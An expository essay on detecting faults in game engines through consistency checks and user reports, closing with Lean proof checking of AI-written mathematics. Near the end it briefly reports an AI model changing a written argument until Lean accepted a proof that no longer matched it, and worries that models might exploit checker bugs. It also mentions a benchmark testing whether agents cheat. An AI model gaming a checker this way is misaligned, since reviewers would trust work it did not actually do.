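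KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. According to KataGo's training site, new large networks arrived in March and April 2026, and the main training run will switch to transformers once enough volunteers have updated their software. Smaller networks remain in use. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, has agents play against a KataGo network with the same architecture as the networks of December 2023 and May 2024. An agent may make at most eight moves and wins only if KataGo resigns, so the test provides little evidence about whether KataGo can still be led into forming a ring.

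The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Their transformer experiment suggests that a change of architecture alone won't remove the weakness, but their transformer was small and had trained for only 563 GPU-days. Someone would have to train a new adversary against the 2026 networks to find out whether they still misjudge rings.

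## Checking whether evaluations are consistent

Training the opponent that exposed KataGo's misjudgement of rings took more than 2,000 GPU-days. A consistency check can find misjudged positions with much less computation. The tester has an engine evaluate two positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing the right answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

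The check also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose the engine gives the values a and b to two positions whose true value is y. Then

|a − b| ≤ |a − y| + |b − y|,

so at least one evaluation is off by half the difference or more. The check can't reveal which one.

### Positions that must have the same value

| Change to the position | Condition | Must the value stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
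| Swap the colours, flip the board top to bottom and give the other player the move | none | yes, with the players' roles reversed |
| Reflect the board left to right | neither side may still castle | yes |
| Rotate the board, or reflect it top to bottom or across a diagonal | no pawns and no castling | yes |
| Play the only legal move | none | yes |
| Play the move the engine recommends | the move really is the best | yes in theory, roughly in practice |
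| Replace a rook or bishop with a queen | none | it should not get worse for the queen's owner, but there are exceptions |

White wins more often than Black in high-level play because White moves first. In the colour-swapped starting position, Black moves first and gets that advantage. White's higher win rate is therefore not a reason to doubt the colour swap, though it gave Svitashev (2021) doubts in *Should the evaluation function be symmetrical for both players?*.

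Reflecting the board left to right moves the king from its starting square to one where the rules don't let it castle, so the test positions must be ones where neither side has castling rights. The reflection doesn't affect how pawns move, because they still advance in the same direction. A rotation, or a top-to-bottom reflection without a colour swap, would make them move sideways or backwards.

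Under perfect play, a forced move can't change the result because the player has no choice, and a recommended move can't change it if it is the best one. In practice, an engine's evaluation drifts a little as the game goes on and the result becomes clearer. If the evaluation is 0.4 on a scale where 1 is a certain win, and the player wins 60 single moves later, it has to rise by an average of 0.01 per move. Fluri and colleagues therefore ignore small differences between the evaluations before and after a move. A large difference means the engine misjudged one of the positions or recommended a bad move.

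The last relation has exceptions, though it sounds the safest because a queen can make every move that a rook or a bishop can. Martin and colleagues write that replacing either piece with a queen can only improve a position, but the replacement can cause stalemate. For example, suppose Black is to move with a king on a8, and White has a rook on c7 and a king on e1. Black must play the king to b8, then White moves the rook to safety and wins. With a queen on c7 instead, Black has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is a draw. A violation of this relation is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

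### Mirror tests for handwritten evaluations

Engine programmers used mirror tests long before researchers wrote papers about them. The engine Crafty has a built-in test, in Debian's *evtest.c*, that evaluates each position in four versions: the original, its left-right reflection, and the colour-swapped copy of each. The test first removes all castling rights, then calls the evaluation directly, without search. It prints any position whose four scores don't match exactly, after allowing for the change of colour.

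In sje's 2013 thread *Position flipping*, one programmer said that running a similar test at every evaluation in debugging mode had caught bugs very early. On another page of the thread, a programmer reported flipping 17,000 positions and finding three more bugs, all of them "ridiculous". bob wrote in the thread that a typical mistake was code that checked the file to the left of a pawn but not the one to the right.

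In Berkepeis's thread *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, a developer of the Komodo engine described a subtler bug. The evaluation checked whether a rook or queen supported a pawn from behind, but looked only at the first such piece it found. In one position, a queen stood directly behind the pawn, with a bishop and then a rook behind the queen. In one orientation, the code found the rook first and counted no support because the bishop blocked it. With the board flipped, it found the queen first and counted the support.

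The developer fixed the bug but said that such fixes rarely make an engine much stronger. In 2013, Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's developers, was about to remove the engine's flipping command because he had found no use for it in years. These tests are good for finding mistakes in handwritten rules, particularly where a programmer has written separate code for White and Black. Their results are harder to interpret once the engine also searches.

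### Contradictions in Leela and Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero's evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Leela searched 400 positions before each evaluation, which the researchers considered enough for superhuman play. For three of their checks they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The rotation and reflection checks needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random, each with the same four pieces for both sides.

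| Check | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force mate. The check found this blunder by a superhuman engine without needing a stronger one.

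The rates for different checks are not directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, the researchers compared seven transformed copies of each position and recorded the largest difference, so each position had more chances to fail. Leela's input is oriented for the player to move, so it is almost the same for a position and its colour-swapped copy. This is probably part of the reason the rate for colour swaps is low.

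More search made Leela more consistent. When it evaluated positions without searching, 11.2% of the recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. That rate fell to 0.2% with 400 positions searched and 0.03% with 3,200. The rate of differences above 0.05 fell more slowly, from 53.9% to 19.5% and then 6.5%. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the failure rates fall in nearly a straight line as search increases. If the trend between 400 and 3,200 continued, making differences above 0.25 ten times rarer would take about 12 times as much search, and doing the same for differences above 0.05 would take about 80 times as much.

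As failures become rarer, random sampling becomes a wasteful way to look for them. Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which breeds positions to make the contradiction as large as possible:

1. Generate 1,000 random positions without pawns.
2. Have Leela evaluate each one and its copy turned through 180 degrees.
3. Select positions with large differences, and combine pairs of them by exchanging pieces.
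4. Make a small random change to each new position, such as moving a piece to another square.
5. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random positions.

The genetic algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations, not access to the network's weights. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of 50,000 positions, or about 25. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%, or about 100 to 250 positions each. It found fewer small differences than random sampling did because it selected for large ones. Positions bred from the same parents may share a single fault, so there may be fewer separate faults than failures. Most of these positions would never occur in a game.

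The researchers then repeated the main checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with its neural network and once with the handwritten evaluation it still included. They adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about 50% against Leela. The neural network version had to search 81,000 positions per evaluation, and the handwritten version about 4.1 million. They also ran the handwritten version with only 81,000 positions, which made it much weaker. The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than 0.25.

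| Check | Network, 81,000 positions | Handwritten, 4.1 million | Handwritten, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Colour swap | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotations and reflections | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

These rates look much worse than Leela's, partly because the engines use different scales. Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning once a win is likely enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced mate. It is fairer to compare the two versions of Stockfish. They played equally well against Leela, yet the network version gave inconsistent evaluations up to about three times as often, so match results would not have predicted the difference. The handwritten version lost most of its advantage in consistency when it searched less, which suggests that the extra search had made it more consistent.

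None of the engines searched for long. At the speed Stockfish reached with its first network, searching 81,000 positions takes less than two thousandths of a second.

### Stockfish at depth 10 and depth 20

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions at a search depth of 10. They used colour swaps, reflections and the "better piece" relation, and compared evaluations after the recommended move. They found deviations for every relation, and showed that their tool could also test the engines Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

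They needed a rule for deciding which differences to count, because a centipawn matters more in a level position than in a won one. For two evaluations x and y that should match, they counted a violation only if both the absolute difference |x − y| and the relative difference

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

exceeded chosen limits. Take limits of 25 centipawns and 0.25. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 differ by 100 centipawns, but the relative difference is only 0.05, so they pass. Evaluations of 50 and 150 also differ by 100, but the relative difference is 0.5, so they fail.

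Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with the original code and data and got nearly the same results. Colour swaps produced violations in 30.9% of cases with the strictest limits (10 centipawns and 0.05) and still did in 10.5% with limits of 100 centipawns and 0.5. The "better piece" relation produced very few violations.

But the original positions included random arrangements, endgames and mate problems, and the search was shallow. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, two of them grandmasters, who all said that depth 10 was not enough for any purpose. One called depth 30 the minimum for serious preparation.

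Deeper search did not remove the contradictions on the original positions, although the researchers had expected it to. At greater depth, violations of the colour swap rose by 6.9 percentage points on average, while those of the reflections fell by about 2 points. Contradictions became rare when the researchers combined deeper search with realistic positions. In 21,000 positions from Lichess games, whose players ranged from amateurs to top grandmasters, the left-right reflection failed in only 3.4% of cases on average at depth 20. Above 30 centipawns, the rate was close to zero. Results for the other relations were similar, and Stockfish 16 produced slightly fewer violations than version 15.

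Whether a tester reported a fault could also depend on the exact search depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead at depth 20, but in the colour-swapped copy it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead. With the limits of 25 centipawns and 0.25, the two evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at 20 and agreed again at 21.

Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. In every case, the violations stopped beyond some depth. They conclude that such a depth always exists, which is plausible, but violations could reappear at depths the searches didn't reach.

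### Why a mirror image changes the search

When Berkepeis asked why Stockfish gave different scores to a position and its colour-swapped copy, other programmers ran the evaluation without the search. Stockfish 8 gave +0.70 for one and −0.70 for the other, as it should, so the difference had to come from the search.

An engine lists the legal moves in an order that depends on which squares the pieces stand on, so reflecting the board changes the order. The order matters because engines search later moves less deeply. Suppose moves X and Y look equally good at first, but Y wins a piece in a way that only a full-depth search can detect. The engine finds this if Y comes first, but may miss it if X comes first, because it then searches Y less deeply. With a deeper search overall, it would probably find it in either order.

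vipermate-journal's *The surprising effects of the “default” move ordering* (2023) describes the same thing in another engine. ViperMate ranks its moves before searching them, and some moves tie. The arbitrary order of the tied moves had a significant effect on what the engine pruned.

Méndez and colleagues had suspected that move order caused the differences but had no evidence. Martin and colleagues tested this by modifying Stockfish to list moves in matching order for a position and its mirror image. At depth 10, the change completely removed 95% of the differences in random positions and about two-thirds of those in Lichess positions. They concluded that the differences were "a feature, not a bug". The initial order is arbitrary because the engine has no information yet about which moves are better, and making it symmetrical would take extra time without making Stockfish stronger.

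The evidence is weaker at depth 20, where the change completely removed only 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% in Lichess positions. It reduced about half of the differences to less than 0.4 of a pawn. Many of the largest differences arose because Stockfish had found a mate in a position but not in its mirror image, which happened in more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions. Matching the order fixed roughly half of those cases. Martin and colleagues could not explain the rest, but the ones they looked at were mostly positions where one side was winning easily.

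Stored results may explain some of the remaining inconsistencies. A position and its mirror image have different keys in the engine's table of earlier results, so different entries overwrite each other in the two searches. The programmers in *Position flipping* pointed out in 2013 that the searches could match exactly only with the table switched off or the keys mirrored too.

### When a contradiction is a fault

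Fluri and colleagues treat every clear contradiction as a bug, and consider such flaws a major barrier to trusting a model with important decisions. Martin and colleagues conclude that consistency checks are not yet an effective way to find real faults in Stockfish. The results are compatible, since Fluri and colleagues gave the engines very little time. The two groups disagree mainly about whether an engine must give correct evaluations or only play good moves.

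An evaluation of 0.3 is never exactly right, since the true value can only be a win, a draw or a loss. The engine uses this estimate to choose a move, and a wrong estimate does no harm if the engine still chooses a good one. An engine that scores a won position at 8 pawns and its mirror image at 12 will probably win both. Some programmers introduce contradictions deliberately. In the discussion Svitashev started, Ed Schröder reported that an engine became stronger when it valued its own queen 1% above its opponent's. Such an engine scores the same position differently depending on which side it is playing. Another programmer suspected that the gain was an artefact of testing.

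People who use an engine to analyse games want the evaluation itself. In *why is the engine move in the italian game vs two knights*, a Lichess user asked why the site had marked a knight attack as an inaccuracy, although the engine recommended the same attack in the colour-swapped position. The players Martin and colleagues interviewed said that the size of a meaningful difference depends on the position. A difference of 30 centipawns can matter in a quiet opening, while one player could accept a loss of 500 in a chaotic position.

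A contradiction can also reveal a bad move, as it did with Leela's rook move. To check whether a given contradiction matters in play, a tester can have the engine search both positions for longer and see whether the recommended move changes. A developer can test whether a whole class of contradictions makes the engine lose games by removing the cause and playing a match.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence that an engine's evaluations are right than failing them is that some are wrong. An engine that evaluated every position as exactly level would pass every check in the table, but its evaluations would be useless. Errors in an endgame database can also be perfectly consistent with one another. If Stockfish's developers forced the order of moves to be symmetrical, Stockfish might miss the winning move Y in both positions in the example above instead of one, which would remove the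 contradiction without correcting the error.

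## Faults found by users and opponents

Users and opponents put engines in situations that developers had not thought to test, and some of them found faults in programs that played far better than they did. They could recognize these faults without having to tell a good move from a slightly better one. In some cases, the program made a move that its own search had not chosen, or misjudged a chase that any beginner can follow to the end.

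### Deep Blue's 44th move

Deep Blue was already losing the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov when it made a rook move that lost at once. Its team resigned after Kasparov's reply. Murray Campbell, one of the developers, said in an interview in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch to a completely different one at the last second.

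The developers could recognise the fault by comparing the move played with the one the program had selected, and they had seen it before. Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, at first dismissed the story, asking who would program an engine to choose a random move. Another forum member quoted the book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue. Hsu wrote that Deep Blue Jr, a smaller version, had given away a pawn in a training game because of the same time-handling bug. A colleague fixed it on the night after Kasparov's win, more than a month after it first appeared. There is no mention in the quoted passages of a test of whether the fix weakened the program, but an engine is unlikely to play worse once it stops discarding the move it selected.

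Kasparov's suspicions of cheating concerned the second game, in which Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move instead of a queen move that he believed would win a pawn. TIME suggested that the cause may have been a move from another game, which it said Deep Blue chose at random because it had too many options and no clear preference. Deep Blue did have a preference in that position. Hyatt posted Deep Blue's log for the bishop move. The program had favoured the queen move until its search reached depth 11, when the queen move's score fell from 55 to 32, below the bishop move's 37. Hyatt's own engine, Crafty, made the same switch in about half a minute. Spectators found both the bishop move and the move TIME described strange, but the log shows that the bishop move came from an ordinary search.

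Campbell also theorized that the bug led Kasparov to overrate Deep Blue and resign the second game in a position that was still a draw, but he didn't know whether this was true. Kasparov's aide told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play.

### AlphaGo after move 78

AlphaGo was in a good position for the first half of its fourth game against Lee. According to Google's match report, commentators then praised Lee's move 78 and called AlphaGo's reply a mistake. Posts by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, reproduced on us-patent.info, show that the program estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

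That collapse was evidence of a fault even without the commentators. If the 70% estimate had been right, it should not have fallen sharply while AlphaGo was playing the moves it rated best, so either the estimate was wrong or one of the moves was bad. In the fifth game, a commentator thought move 48 might be a similar mistake, but Google acknowledged in its report that the move might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won that game, so the result didn't settle whether the move was a mistake.

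Hassabis said that day that the team didn't yet know what had happened, according to Inverse. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told reporters it was "hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", according to beSUCCESS. AlphaGo had learned largely by playing against itself, and its developers could not predict where the gaps in its knowledge would be.

Three months later, AlphaGo developer Aja Huang gave a talk. Forum members discussed it in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread started by wineandgolover. Huang's slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The right reply may have been too deep in the search tree, or the network may have trained on too few similar positions. The latest version answered move 78 correctly when the team gave it the position, but one correct answer doesn't show that a program handles similar positions. A forum member who watched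 the recording gathered that the main change was more training.

DeepMind's accounts of the repair differ in emphasis. In a 2017 article reposted by techyes, Hassabis said "It's not like a traditional program where you just fix a bug", and that developers had to get the program to explore the area it didn't understand. According to the article, DeepMind could not rely on ordinary self-play to fill the gaps. Silver later said that the way to correct such errors was more rounds of reinforcement learning, according to *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*.

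The next public version, AlphaGo Master, trained both its networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, as Okun reported from the 2017 match with Ke Jie. DeepMind tested a prototype in fast, unofficial online games, where it beat more than 50 of the world's top players, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017). The new version was clearly not weaker overall, but so much had changed that one can't tell from these games which change removed the fault or how that change alone affected AlphaGo's strength.

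### Libratus's overnight repairs

Libratus's developers expected opponents to find weaknesses and had prepared a way to repair them during the match. In the early betting rounds, Libratus mostly played from a strategy calculated in advance for a limited set of bet sizes. If an opponent bet some other amount, Libratus rounded the bet to a nearby size and responded to that.

A simplified example shows how rounding can lose money. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and the opponent bluffs $150 on the last bet of the hand, with cards that lose whenever the program calls. The program should fold 60% of the time, which makes the bluff worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. Against a $200 bet, the same reasoning says to fold two-thirds of the time. A program that rounds $150 up to $200 therefore folds too often, and the bluff earns

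2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 150 ≈ $17.

Libratus knew many bet sizes in these rounds, so its rounding errors were smaller. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explain how it reduced them further:

1. At the end of each day, the program listed the bet sizes that the four professionals had used most in the first betting round.
2. It chose some of these for repair, based on how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from a size it already knew.
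3. Overnight, a supercomputer calculated a response to each chosen size.
4. In the morning, the program added the responses whose calculation had settled down sufficiently.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, add that each new response also covered nearby bet sizes.

The professionals' choices showed where to look for weaknesses in Libratus, and the computer could measure the distance between two bets, so nobody had to decide whether the program had played a hand badly. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Tuomas Sandholm describes the targets as holes the professionals had "identified and exploited", and says the program patched the top three each night. But a popular bet size wasn't necessarily profitable, and the method could also miss weaknesses unrelated to bet size.

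Most of the repairs were meant to work against any opponent. The developers also used a riskier kind, which assumed that the opponent would always choose the new bet size, but Libratus played that response only if the opponent chose that size most of the time. Libratus won the 120,000-hand match by 147 mbb per hand. Brown and Sandholm tested other parts of the program separately, but their article gives no figure for how much the overnight repairs contributed. This can't be inferred from the professionals' results, because the professionals were also changing their play during the 20 days.

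### Leela Zero and ladders

A ladder is one of the first tactics a Go player learns. It begins when a stone has one liberty left. The defender extends the stone to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the chase continues diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the chain escapes and the attacker is left with many weak stones. The sequence may last 60 moves, but each side has only one sensible move each turn, so a novice can work out the result.

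Leela Zero, which volunteers trained by self-play, often got ladders wrong. In January 2018, a contributor to the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) noticed it placing a stone in the path of a ladder as if to break it, although the stone didn't stop the chase. In the same thread, moha suggested that training had not corrected such errors because a small network's opponent in self-play can't read ladders either, so the network doesn't learn to avoid them.

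xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, turned the complaints into a test that others could repeat. It used one position where a ladder works and one where it fails, each from both players' sides, and gave seven of Leela Zero's networks 2,000 visits per position.

| Network number | Size (blocks of layers) | Ladder that works | Ladder that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | wrong | right |
| 57 and 91 | 5 and 6 | right | right |
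| 116, 157 and 173 | 10, 15 and 20 | right | wrong |
| 258 | 40 | right | right |

Three later, larger networks read a few steps of the ladder and stopped too soon, an error that the earliest network avoided. The 40-block network got all four cases right without reading the ladder at all, which made xela wonder whether a bigger network was the solution.

Another user, Dave Sigaty, soon found a counterexample with network 266. Sigaty added a ladder breaker on the far side of the board, and the network recommended a reply that didn't repair the ladder. In 1.3 million visits, the search tried the defender's escape only three times. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, the network's estimate began to fall within 2,000 visits. The search could read the ladder, but the network kept directing it to other moves. KataGo handled the same position in 252 visits.

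Researchers found similar errors in other programs. Facebook's ELF OpenGo team tested its program on 100 ladders, according to a passage quoted in *Elf OpenGo paper released*. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 passes generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested the networks without search. The researchers froze each network and trained only a small extra output to predict whether the chased stones would escape, so it could succeed only if the network already contained the necessary information. Their results on 166,500 test patterns agreed with ELF OpenGo's.

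KataGo's developers repaired the fault with a handwritten module. Wang and colleagues report that it works out the ladders and gives the results to the network as an input. Leela Zero's volunteers could have done the same, but their project followed AlphaGo Zero in learning without human knowledge. A contributor to the *Leela Zero progress thread* pointed out that DeepMind had left ladders out to show that a program could learn them by itself. Another proposed renaming the project "Leela One" and teaching it ladders.

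### Bugs that anyone can reproduce

Many user reports concern faults that don't involve judging a position. In March 2024 a contributor added an entry to Leela Chess Zero's public issue tracker about the command "go nodes 0". The number sets how many positions the engine searches, but with 0 the search never ended. Anyone could reproduce the fault by typing the command and waiting. The developers marked it as a good first task for a new contributor.

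Stockfish's early release notes describe similar cases. Some users reported that version 2.1 had trouble reading its opening book, a file of prepared moves. The developers fixed the fault in version 2.1.1 and said they didn't need to retest the engine's strength because its search had not changed. Version 2.2.2 fixed a fault that made Stockfish move immediately in a few rare positions. A user could notice this by watching the clock, even if the move was good.

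Reports about the evaluation are harder to act on. If a user complains that Stockfish scores a blocked position as winning, the developers can often confirm the error with a longer search or an endgame database, but they then have to find a change that corrects the score without making the engine worse elsewhere.

### When a repair costs strength

KataGo's ladder module repaired one weakness but introduced another. Occasionally the right plan is to chase stones along a ladder that doesn't work, because the attacker's moves help capture another group on the far side of the board. Lee once won a famous game this way. When the module marks a ladder as failing, the network is less likely to examine the chase. KataGo's developer, Wu, accepted this weakness because ordinary ladders are easily 100 times more common than such positions.

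Here the repair fixed a common fault at the expense of a rare one. Repairs for rare faults often have the opposite effect, since extra code may slow the engine slightly in every game. Near an even score, 1 Elo is worth about 0.00144 of a point per game. If a repair costs 1 Elo and the fault loses half a point whenever it occurs, the repair pays for itself only if the fault occurs in more than

0.00144 / 0.5 = 0.0029

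of all games, or about one in 350. If the fault is much rarer than that, an SPRT match would probably reject the change, and for a developer who only wants to win more games, that would be the right decision.

A fault that is rare in ordinary play matters more when an opponent knows about it. A player using the cyclic exploit against KataGo can steer most games towards the same mistake. Someone analysing a blocked position also needs a correct evaluation, however rare such positions are. A match between two versions of the same engine tests neither situation, so developers have to decide separately how much strength to give up for a repair. Stockfish's developers gave up about 0.4 Elo to display correct lines of play, but they aren't obliged to do the same for every fault that users report.

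### Faults that nobody reported

At Huang's talk, someone asked how many more holes like the one in the fourth game AlphaGo had. Nobody could tell from Lee's five games. They weren't a random sample, because Lee was trying to find a weakness, and even if they had been, one collapse would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. Fifty games without a collapse would still allow a rate of about 6%. Issue trackers can't be used to estimate the rate of faults either, because they record complaints but not the number of games or searches that went well.

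Users also report only the faults they can recognise. *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classic collection of Go problems, includes one so hard that programs like AlphaZero have not produced a definitive answer, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). A user given a wrong answer to that problem would have nothing to check it against.

After Chinook's 1992 match with Tinsley, its developers discovered that some of its endgame databases contained errors. The result of the first game had depended on the faulty entries, and Chinook was lucky not to lose. Before the 1994 rematch, the developers tested every part of the evaluation separately and found several glaring errors, some of which could have lost a game. The search had helped to hide these errors because it picks the best move for each side, so a wrong score deep in the tree often doesn't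 change the move the program plays. The developers warned that such bugs can stay hidden for years.

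## General models where an exact checker exists

The rules of chess determine who won a game even when nobody can judge the moves. A program can also check some of the work that general AI models do, such as whether a mathematical proof obeys the rules of logic, whether code passes its tests, or whether an answer matches a known one. Each of these checks covers only part of the task, and some of the checkers have had faults.

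### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs. Like HOL4, the prover behind Hurd's chess endgame tables, it relies on a small core program, called the kernel, to check every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. One rule is that if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true. The kernel rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it.

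This lets people check proofs too long for anyone to read. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Reading that much at one line per second would take five months without a break. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes any step that the author skipped or assumed.

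Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 mathematics papers in a release by OpenAI, about 45% of which include some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches. That all three lacked Lean code is weak evidence for Lean, since it would happen about 17% of the time if the three were picked at random. Xena also warns that Lean code written by an AI model needs further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's release.

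### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

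Many users also run proofs through nanoda, a second checker that a different programmer wrote in a different language. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two checkers had unrelated bugs and the proof happened to get past both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the kernel bug came to light, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had adapted that code from the kernel. Nalimov's endgame checker, which shared code with the generator, had a similar weakness.

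There are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). Breitner wrote one that has a formal proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had worried that AI models might look for kernel bugs instead of proving the statements they were given. Breitner has not seen a model do this without explicit instructions.

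### Does the formal theorem mean what its author intended?

No checker can verify that the theorem in the file is the one the author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Lean will therefore accept a proof that two different numbers can have a difference of 0. The proof is valid for that definition of subtraction, but it would mislead a reader who assumed the usual one.

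The same issue arose with a much harder theorem in October 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it in 1999, and more than 800 papers assume it or something stronger. ETH concerns 3-SAT, a problem with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and ETH states that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, so the time still grows exponentially with n.

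OpenAI's model found an algorithm that counts the settings that work. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as a polynomial in the size of the input multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where O stands for an unknown constant factor. Without that factor, the exponent is n times log log n / √log n. This fraction approaches 0 as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, which contradicts ETH.

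OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper's, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. If n is 2^1,000,000 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is about 0.02 in the paper's version and 0.40 in the Lean version. Both fractions approach 0 as n grows, so both running times refute ETH, but the kernel has checked only the slower one.

Nobody could have tested the result by running the algorithm, because any experiment would have tested only its exhaustive search. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

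Someone therefore had to read the formal theorem. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what a reader has to establish, including whether the Lean definitions describe ordinary 3-SAT and measure running time properly. Szeider read OpenAI's version the day after the announcement and found that it correctly states the intended result, with the slower time. Anthropic kept its statement short so that people could check it, and acknowledged that no machine had confirmed that the statement matched the paper. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that AI models made that comparison, and that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' statements.

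This reading takes far less work than checking a proof. OpenAI published ten other results with a file that names 12 main theorems and their assumptions. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that a reader checking the translation has 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages.

### Two refutations compared with two databases

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found their algorithms on the same day, October 16. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two discoveries as independent and says Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human input. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

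The closest parallel in games is the recalculation that exposed the wrong entries in Chinook's databases. A program can compare two databases entry by entry, but there is little to compare between two refutations of ETH beyond their conclusion. Here, both papers also give the same formula for the running time, which makes it less likely that two faulty arguments reached the same answer by chance.

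Two proofs can still share a gap. Both companies' Lean files measured time on an idealised machine that theorists use, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Comparing the two results would not have revealed this mismatch, because they agreed. Carlos Toledo noticed it by reading the files. On November 6, Toledo reported machine-checked proofs that closed the gap for both companies, though some connecting steps were still in prose, according to Novaknown. Both companies relied on Lean, so a bug in Lean's kernel could have affected both results.

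O'Donnell and Kintali knew the result before they started, so their proofs are not independent discoveries. But they wrote for human readers and aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time. A mathematician who doubts Lean or the formal definitions can follow a short proof without relying on either.

### Correct proofs that people don't yet understand

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between finding any formal proof of a theorem and faithfully translating a written argument. An AI model asked to translate a written argument may change it until Lean accepts the proof. The paper reports that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't make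 the result less true if the formal theorem is right, but it means Lean has not checked the explanation that people will read.

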